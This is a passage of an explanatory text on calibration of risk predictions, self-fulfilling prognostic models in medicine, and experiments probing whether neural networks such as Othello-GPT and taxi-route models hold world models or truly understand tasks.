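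Conversely, if patients with a score of 0.04 are in fact ill 8% of the time, anyone whose threshold lies between those two numbers makes the wrong choice for those patients and would gain by reading the score as 0.08. So a predictor is calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on its scores could gain by reinterpreting them, whatever their costs. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the result to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997, and argue that this property is what calibration means for decision-makers.

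The result is useful because it holds however a user weighs the harms of different errors. A developer can't know every user's weighting, but a clinic with a threshold of 0.05 and a surgical team with a threshold of 0.60 can both use the same calibrated scores without adjusting them.

Calibration also lets a user estimate the loss from decisions using the scores alone, which Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) call precise loss estimation in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. Their example of a system that falls short is one that Wisconsin's public schools used to predict whether pupils would graduate on time. Officials sorted the pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The average score in each category didn't match the category's graduation rate, but the high-risk pupils did graduate least often. A school can use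 scores like these to decide whom to help first, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many pupils will drop out.

### Two calibrated predictors

Like the program that gave every answer a score of 0.71, a calibrated predictor may not help tell patients apart. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and still assigns a loss of 19 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment. Predictor A gives everyone a score of 0.10, the base rate. Predictor B gives 0.50 to 150 patients, of whom 75 are ill, and 0.029 to the other 850, of whom 25 are ill.

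| Predictor | Score | Patients | Ill | Decision at a threshold of 0.05 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | Treat | 900 × 1 = 900 |
| B | 0.50 | 150 | 75 | Treat | 75 × 1 = 75 |
| B | 0.029 | 850 | 25 | Don't treat | 25 × 19 = 475 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, apart from the rounding of 25/850 to 0.029. Neither leaves the hospital with any swap regret, and the hospital could have forecast its costs correctly with either, but the total cost is 900 with A and 550 with B. Calibration guarantees that users who trust a set of scores do at least as well as users who reinterpret the same scores. The guarantee does not cover how they would have done with better scores.

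The difference comes from how well each predictor discriminates between ill and healthy patients. The AUROC is 0.5 for A and 0.83 for B. How much B's better discrimination is worth depends on the costs. If a missed case cost more than 33, the threshold would fall below 25/850. The hospital would then treat everyone whichever predictor it used, and B would save nothing.

B also harms different people from A, which its lower total doesn't show. With A, 900 healthy people are treated unnecessarily and every ill person is treated. With B, only 75 healthy people are treated unnecessarily, but 25 ill people go untreated. Whether this is an improvement depends entirely on how many unnecessary treatments we judge to be as bad as one missed case, which is 19 here.

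One of the models in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* resembled predictor A in its lack of discrimination. It used only vital signs, couldn't identify low-risk patients and scored nearly everyone above the threshold of 0.091. Later models added laboratory results and then demographic details, which lowered the risk estimates of patients who were younger, lighter or in less acute units. The scores fell on average in every tenth of the risk range. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate however little information a model has, so at least one of the models must have been miscalibrated, unlike predictor A. The added information therefore doesn't fully explain the fall, although the paper describes it as expected when a model gains information.

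### Calibration error and harm

The size of a calibration error is a poor guide to the damage it does. Suppose the hospital's system gives 500 patients a score of 0.04 when 8% of them are ill. The score is below 0.05, so the hospital leaves them untreated and misses 40 cases, for a loss of 760. Treating them all would have led to a loss of 460, one for each healthy patient, so an error of 0.04 added 300 to the loss.

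Now suppose the system gives 500 patients a score of 0.50 when 80% of them are ill. The error is 0.30, and both it and the ECE are more than seven times as large as before. But 0.50 and 0.80 are both far above the treatment threshold, so the hospital would treat all these patients with either score, and the error does no harm.

A different decision can reverse this. If a needless operation causes 3 units of harm and a missed case causes 2, the threshold for operating is 0.60. A surgeon who trusts the score of 0.50 doesn't operate, and the 400 missed cases cause 400 × 2 = 800 units of harm. Operating on everyone would have meant 100 needless operations and 100 × 3 = 300 units of harm, so the error now adds 500.

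Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose a measure that takes account of this. For a given decision, they calculate how much the user's average payoff would rise if someone recalibrated the scores. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such rise over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Hu and Wu show that

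ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

where each distinct score counts as a separate group in the ECE. A low ECE therefore does limit the harm to every user, but often the limit is far above the actual loss. For the patients with a score of 0.04, the ECE is 0.04 and the upper limit is 0.08. The hospital's loss is 0.6 per patient, or about 0.03 after dividing by 19 to put its costs on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because of that rescaling, even a small CDL can matter when the stakes are high. For a hospital that assigns a loss of 19 to a missed case, a CDL of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.19 per patient, or 190 per 1,000 patients, compared with Predictor B's total loss of 550.

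Scores can also be very close to calibrated and still lead to the wrong decision every time. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It never rains on the 50.01% days and always rains on the 49.99% days. Moving every forecast to 50%, a change of 0.01 percentage points, would make them perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one.

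Putting both forecasts in one group gives an ECE of zero, while putting each in its own group gives 0.5001. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, recalibration would raise the average payoff from 0 to 1, a gain of almost exactly twice the ECE. The example shows why the upper bound needs its factor of 2, which Hartline and colleagues leave out when they state the bound.

### Estimating the loss from records

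Nobody can estimate CDL reliably from a finite set of records. Suppose patients' scores are perfectly calibrated and spread continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. No two patients have the same score, so each score appears in the records with a single outcome, 0 or 1. With hindsight, a rule could replace every score with the outcome that followed it. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the apparent gain would be at least 1/9 however many patients there were, although the true CDL is zero.

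*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) names two conflicting qualities of a calibration measure. A measure is testable if analysts can check from data that it is small, and actionable if a small value limits the harm to users. ECE is testable only for systems whose scores take a limited set of values, which excludes many standard models. The paper's alternative, the cutoff calibration error, is testable in general, but its guarantee covers only reinterpretations that keep the scores in the same order. It therefore does not cover the umbrella carrier, who needed to reverse that order.

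Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to change how they act. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, limits the regret of users who first round each score to a coarse grid, so that many cases share each rounded score. Halving the uncertainty in this measure takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight times as many for a version of ECE that also rounds the scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another measure, rankECE, is also both testable and actionable.

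Developers can also settle for a guarantee weaker than calibration. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) describes one such guarantee, low decision swap regret. It means that users who act on the predictions do about as well as they would with any rule from a chosen set, even a rule that takes the recommended action into account. This guarantee requires much less data than calibration.

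### Calibration within groups

All of these measures average over patients with similar scores, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 0.80 confidence and gets 800 right, so that it looks perfectly calibrated. It could have got 475 of 500 right (95%) for one half of the patients and 325 of 500 (65%) for the other. Patients in the second half would then get a wrong answer 35% of the time, when the score implies 20%.

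The consequences can be worse near a decision threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.04 and 40 are ill, but the illness affects 1% of the younger half and 7% of the older half. At a threshold of 0.05, the hospital treats none of them. Missing the 35 cases among the older patients results in a loss of 665, while treating all 500 older patients would have resulted in a loss of 465. There is no swap regret, because changing the decision for everyone with a score of 0.04 would not have reduced the total loss. The hospital could have reduced its loss by 200 only by using the patients' ages, and the guarantee doesn't cover rules that use anything besides the score.

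A stronger requirement is calibration within groups. For every score p and every group g,

P(y = 1 | c = p, group = g) = p

A well-known failure of this kind involved a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than health. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examines the case using synthetic records. When the score was converted into a predicted number of health conditions, it underestimated the number for Black patients by 0.65 more than for White patients.

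The paper also looks for miscalibrated groups without using race or sex. It finds them from 148 features of the previous year's records, such as diagnoses, costs and medications. In a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their training target, predicting health instead of cost narrowed the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions. The margins of error leave out the sampling uncertainty in the original patients, but the result agrees with Obermeyer's. It also suggests that a good part of the problem came from choosing to predict cost, which recalibrating the predicted costs would not have fixed.

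A developer can require calibration in many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. But the groups can't be arbitrarily small, because observed rates in small groups are unreliable. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient give more than a million possible combinations, and most hospitals have no patients in most of them. In a group of 400 with an illness rate of 20%, the observed rate is typically within about two percentage points of the true rate. In a group of four, the typical error is 20 points. In a group of one, the observed rate is always 0% or 100%, and it becomes known too late to use.

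For this reason, no frequency guarantee settles a single case. The same woman might get 0.10 from predictor A and 0.50 from predictor B, even though both are calibrated. The first score is the rate of illness among everyone who comes to the hospital, and the second is the rate among the 150 patients B groups together. More information might place her in a group with a rate of 0.02 or 0.90. A doctor can justify treating her on the grounds that treating everyone with a score above 0.05 keeps the average cost down. That is a good reason for the policy, but it doesn't show that she is ill or will benefit from treatment.

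### When acting changes the outcome

The no-swap-regret guarantee assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, because it compares the costs of different actions while holding the outcome fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis, since the patient either has the illness at the time of the test or doesn't. It usually isn't reasonable for a prognosis, such as the probability of surviving six months, because doctors choose treatments to change the outcome.

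*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these consequences with a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to limit it to patients with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem most justifiable. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lost the treatment were the ones it helped, and the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

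As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The model learns from records in which everyone had radiotherapy, so its scores are 0.60 and 0.40, both perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.60. After the change of policy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 20 in the fast-growing group survive. Twenty more people have died, but the AUROC has risen to 0.71 because the difference between the groups is larger. Someone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

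Doctors already use some prognostic scores in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment is sensible if it is futile, but a prediction of poor survival among treated patients doesn't show that it is.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and they prove that a self-fulfilling model can still harm patients. Their theorem covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose score is above a threshold. The model does harm if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a group that benefited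 from it, or to treat a group that the treatment hurts.

In this setting, a change in AUROC has opposite meanings in different circumstances:

| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
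| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

If doctors use a model to give an effective drug only to people at high risk of a heart attack, that group's risk moves closer to everyone else's. The model then becomes worse at separating people who have heart attacks from those who don't, and its AUROC falls because the drug is working. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUROC fell would be ending a successful policy.

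Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed in simulations that harmful self-fulfilling models don't require extreme treatment effects. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. But the simulations kept the theorem's simple setting, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals. Continuous features and past policies that already varied between patients remain to be studied.

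### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have revealed the change at the cancer centre, because only 20% of patients with a score of 0.40 were now surviving. But it would have flagged a beneficial change in the same way. If 30% of a high-risk group used to have heart attacks and an effective drug reduces that to 20%, the old score of 0.30 is now too high.

The paper's second main result follows from this. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it has not changed any group's outcome rate. Calibration on past data means that the model's score for each group equals the group's outcome rate under the old policy. Calibration after deployment means that the same score also equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be the same. For each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome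 rate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. In their own example, if the centre had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated. The centre would also have achieved its aim of sparing 100 people the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, but patients also care about other outcomes, such as side effects.

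Updating the model can make matters worse, although it is commonly recommended when performance drifts. If the cancer centre retrained its model on the new records, the scores would become 0.60 and 0.20. They would be calibrated again, with an AUROC of 0.71, but the centre would continue to withhold radiotherapy from the patients who needed it. The new records would contain no evidence that those patients could have done better with radiotherapy, because none of them received it.

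### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The remedy is to predict what would happen under each available treatment. At the cancer centre, such a model would give patients with slow-growing tumours a 0.60 probability of survival with or without radiotherapy, and patients with fast-growing tumours 0.40 with it and 0.20 without it. The expected benefit of radiotherapy is therefore zero for the first group and 0.20 for the second. The centre would treat only the fast-growing tumours, halving its use of radiotherapy without any additional deaths.

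These predictions are harder to obtain because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues name two sources of data: large randomized trials with detailed patient information, and ordinary records that include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, a model's estimate of the treatment's effect would include some of the effect of strength.

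Predicted benefits need their own calibration. Among patients with a predicted benefit of 0.20, the average benefit should be 0.20. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) warns that miscalibrated benefits can misguide doctors and lead patients to choices that don't fit their preferences. It also says that existing methods lack a good test for this kind of calibration. Checking predicted benefits also takes more data than checking predicted survival rates. With 200 treated patients and a true survival rate of 40%, the observed rate is typically within about three percentage points of the true one. With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and true survival rates of 40% and 20%, the observed difference is typically off by about six points.

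Well-calibrated outcome predictions are only weak evidence that a model's treatment effect is correct. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tests predictions for people who take statins, which lower cholesterol. For men already on statins, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.023. When the statin effect was multiplied by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, the gap stayed between 0.021 and 0.026 and was smallest at 1.2. Moderate errors in the effect therefore do little damage to the risk predictions, which is reassuring, but a check that changes so little with a 20% error in the effect can't confirm that the effect is correct.

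A cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers have access to a model, directly tests whether the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best design. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time, and outcomes may already have been improving or worsening. Van Amsterdam and colleagues read the guidance from the US and European medicines regulators as focusing on monitoring predictive performance. Such monitoring would have shown better discrimination for the cancer centre's model after its use had led to 20 deaths.

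## Experiments that test whether models understand

The cancer centre's model predicted survival accurately but held no information about what radiotherapy does to a tumour. Its builders could have known this, because they chose the one feature it used. Nobody chooses what a large neural network learns from its training data, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Some read and alter the network's internal activity. Others change problems the network can already solve, or give it tasks its training is unlikely to have covered.

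### The board inside Othello-GPT

A model's internal activity is easiest to interpret when the "world" is small and its rules are known exactly, as in a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training data were 20 million randomly generated legal games. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

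Othello-GPT hadn't simply memorized the games, so it is not a version of LOOK-UP. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game that began with one particular move. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

To find out what it had learned instead, the researchers used a probe, a second, much simpler program that learns to work out some fact from the network's internal numbers. Each of the network's eight layers produces 512 numbers as it processes a list of moves, and the probe learned to work out from such numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers knew the true board for every position, so they could train the probe on some positions and test it on others. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares.

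This result is limited evidence of understanding because the probe does some learning of its own. A probe attached to an untrained network got about three-quarters of the squares right, since even random calculations preserve some information about the list of moves. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

So Li and colleagues altered the representation. They took a game in progress, chose one square, and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe detected a different colour there, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network used its internal board, its predictions should now have fitted the altered board, and they did. Measured against the moves that would be legal on the altered board, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the numbers were left alone. The method worked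 just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which the network can't have seen, with 0.06 errors. Because changing the internal board changed the predictions, the network must have been using it.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, and these got more than 20% of the squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", which swap colours after every move, rather than as black and white. A linear probe for those categories was right about 99.6% of squares, and they could change how the network represented a square by adding a fixed set of numbers to each layer. The earlier probes had failed because they tested for the wrong feature, which is a good reason to be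 careful with any claim that a network lacks a representation when the evidence is that a probe didn't find it.

Othello-GPT meets the definition of a world model because it has an internal board that guides its moves. Later work suggests that this result wasn't a fluke. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had formed a representation of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). On a model-based account of understanding, these networks understand something about Othello.

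How much such models understand is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board appeared. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal, so a few simple rules could be enough to predict the legal moves. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its late moves correctly, which suggests that it uses both the board and some simpler rules. Millière and Buckner cite research that describes Othello-GPT's method as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together produce a reliable prediction. They also note that there is no evidence that the network uses its board to plan by simulating several moves ahead.

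### A map of Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves is poor evidence of an accurate world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until all the columns are full. A move is legal if the column has room left, so a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, would move legally in more than 99% of positions.

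They proposed a stricter test, which they call sequence compression. When two different sequences lead to the same position, exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so a model with an accurate picture of the world should accept the same ones.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks. All three were excellent by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. For pairs of intersections that hadn't been paired in training,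 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

On the compression test, where a perfect map scores 1, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers then drew the street map implied by thousands of routes from the third model, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map and drew a map from those routes. It looked much more like Manhattan.

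The errors mattered when the driver had to leave the planned route. The researchers tested this by randomly replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks did far better, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the chance was 75%.

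All the evidence against the models in this experiment came from their outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect it from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time.

They also showed that the model used this map. In one test, they edited its activity to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection. Other tests found that the model also represented the streets between intersections and had a kind of compass that pointed towards the destination.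 When the researchers disabled the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, a model with a good map drives down streets that don't exist because it loses track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The signal was weakest late in a long ride with the destination still far away, which almost never happened in training. Training rides began about 9 moves from their destination, but the typical distance was 32 in the test used to draw the map.

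The compression test results fit this explanation too. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal activity encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes. The failures came from the long and unusual rides that the test required.

If the model makes errors because it loses track of its position, strengthening the position signal should help. Doing so raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still well short of 1, so losing track of position probably isn't the only cause. Losing track may explain why the implied map looked so much worse than one with random errors, because errors that come from a mistaken position follow a pattern.

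The original conclusion still holds for the other two models. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Vafa's figure of more than 90% was an average over all test cases, which is an easier standard. One of these two models was the best of the three at finding short routes, even though its map was poor.

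The training data seem to matter more than the size of the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with a network of 88 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in Vafa's largest, and found that adding layers improved the results substantially while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that models of this narrow, deep design stayed on real streets more often than the large one when all were trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar effect of the data in Othello. A model trained on random games did well on their tests, but one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when they forced unusual moves. Experts avoid most of the positions that would show a model what the rules forbid. Hospital records may have the same limitation, since they mostly contain the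 decisions of competent doctors.

The two accounts of understanding lead to different conclusions about the taxi model. It can count as understanding the street plan on a model-based account. On an ability-based account, which matters more to a passenger on a long ride, it understands Manhattan only over short distances.

### Orbits and Newton's law

Othello and street plans have a fixed number of positions, but many scientific and engineering problems depend on continuous quantities such as mass and speed. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law that also applies to much else:

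F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would stop at Kepler or get as far as Newton.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

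The researchers then examined the network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to settle on when a few examples fit several rules. A physicist who sees a few examples of a new quantity will try to express it in terms of mass, distance and velocity. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should do the same after a little further training on such a quantity.

In 100 such tests, the network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different physical states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues also gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of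 five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the comparison system was given the planets' masses and the network was given only their paths. The paths contain little information about the masses, since the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another and the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. But the force on a heavier planet is greater, so the network could have learned how gravity bends an orbit and still have got the sizes of the forces wrong. Missing masses don't easily explain, however, why the network gave different answers for systems in nearly identical states, so the experiment is still good evidence that the network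 wasn't applying one physical law throughout.

The result also doesn't rule out that neural networks can learn such laws. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the failure as an open question and looks for the answer in the network's inductive biases.

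The same method found weaker evidence of understanding in Othello. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether each network gave the same answer for two games that reached the same board. A network already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that started from scratch. The pretrained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which were all that its original training required it to predict.

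Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal patterns. The grouping is useful there because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often still legal. But a representation that suits the task a network was trained on can be of little help with a different task. This is a practical concern for anyone who adapts a network trained to predict, for example, the next entry in a patient's record to a new task.

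### Changed problems

Most people who rely on a commercial language model cannot inspect its internal activity, but they can change a question slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should. These experiments bear on the ability-based account. Changed test items exposed BERT's use of the word "not" in the same way.

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The reasoning needed to solve a problem stayed the same, so a model that could do the reasoning should have done about equally well on every version. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the size of the drop varied widely. Google's small Gemma 2 model fell from 87% to 79%,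 while OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at about 95%.

A second experiment added a sentence that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those he picks on the last day are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for the weakest models, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

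Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that the statistics didn't support such a strong reading of the first experiment. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score will vary by about four points from one set to the next by chance, so it might score 76% on one set and 84% on another. They also noted that the new problems didn't always use numbers from the same range as the originals. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model could understand a problem and still get it wrong by multiplying incorrectly.

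The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, but it also has another possible explanation. Writers of school problems seldom include irrelevant details, so a model trained on thousands of such problems may have learned to use every number it is given. Pupils use the same shortcut. It would be dangerous in a hospital, where a patient's notes contain many numbers unrelated to the present complaint. The models tested are now two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful.

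Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied the compression test to commercial language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. When the clues fixed everyone's place, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. The researchers then gave it pairs of incomplete clue sets that were worded differently but left exactly the same arrangements possible. Any further clue consistent with one set is also consistent with the other, so GPT-4 should have treated them alike. Its compression score was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models reached 0.53. A user who saw only the solved puzzles would not have noticed this failure. The low scores are limited evidence, however, because the taxi model failed the same kind of test even though its internal record of its position was correct.

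### Correct definitions and wrong applications

The doubt about GPT-4's bar exam score applies to any test designed for people. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people. They call it a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend, when a model correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person but then fails in a way that no person who understood would.

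"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. The model then fills in the missing word of a poem with that scheme, but chooses one that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether its word rhymes, it correctly says no.

To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, the reported failure rates were 55% for judging whether something was an example of the concept, 40% for producing an example and 40% for editing one.

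The 55% error rate for classification is scaled so that pure guessing counts as 100%. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the raw error rate. The models therefore misclassified roughly 27% of the cases, which is still a lot for models that had just given the right definition.

On an ability-based account, the result shows that defining a concept and applying it are separate abilities in these models, and that tests of the first are poor evidence of the second. It is less clear that the models lack the concept. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A language model processes text as tokens rather than sounds or letters, so it may know what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one. Tokenization doesn't explain the failures in game theory or cognitive biases, however. The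 argument that the models lack the concept also assumes that people who can define a concept can nearly always apply it, which many teachers of statistics would doubt.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar tasks

A model has seen thousands of arithmetic problems, which gives it an advantage even when a test changes the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems, tries to remove this advantage with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that resemble simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as success. People can solve all of the environments.

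When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model had scored 62.7%.

That score comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, passing it the state of the game and carrying out the actions it chooses. The foundation uses the Standard harness for every company's models, so it treats these scores as the fair comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works. OpenAI says the model "saturates" the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general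 intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work.

The two scores illustrate why the S in "S understands T" has to be specified. The model is the same in both cases, but with OpenAI's memory features it can do things that it can't do with the Standard harness. A hospital that buys a system because of the higher score should check that it is getting the same model and memory features.

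The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only interpolate between familiar examples. To succeed, a player must work out unexplained rules by learning what each action changes, which is close to answering the "what if" questions in Woodward's criterion. The cause of the rise is much less clear. Developers knew the test's format from March onwards and could have trained their models on similar games. If they did, the models may have become good at exploring small games with hidden rules, which is a real ability but narrower than being able to learn any unfamiliar task.

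The scores also don't show whether a model represents each game accurately or relies on a collection of rules that happen to work, as Othello-GPT partly seems to do. To find out, researchers would have to edit the model's internals, which they have so far done mostly on small networks. The games are also more forgiving than many real problems, because a player who doesn't know what an action does can usually try it and see.

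## Experiments on how well language models judge their own answers

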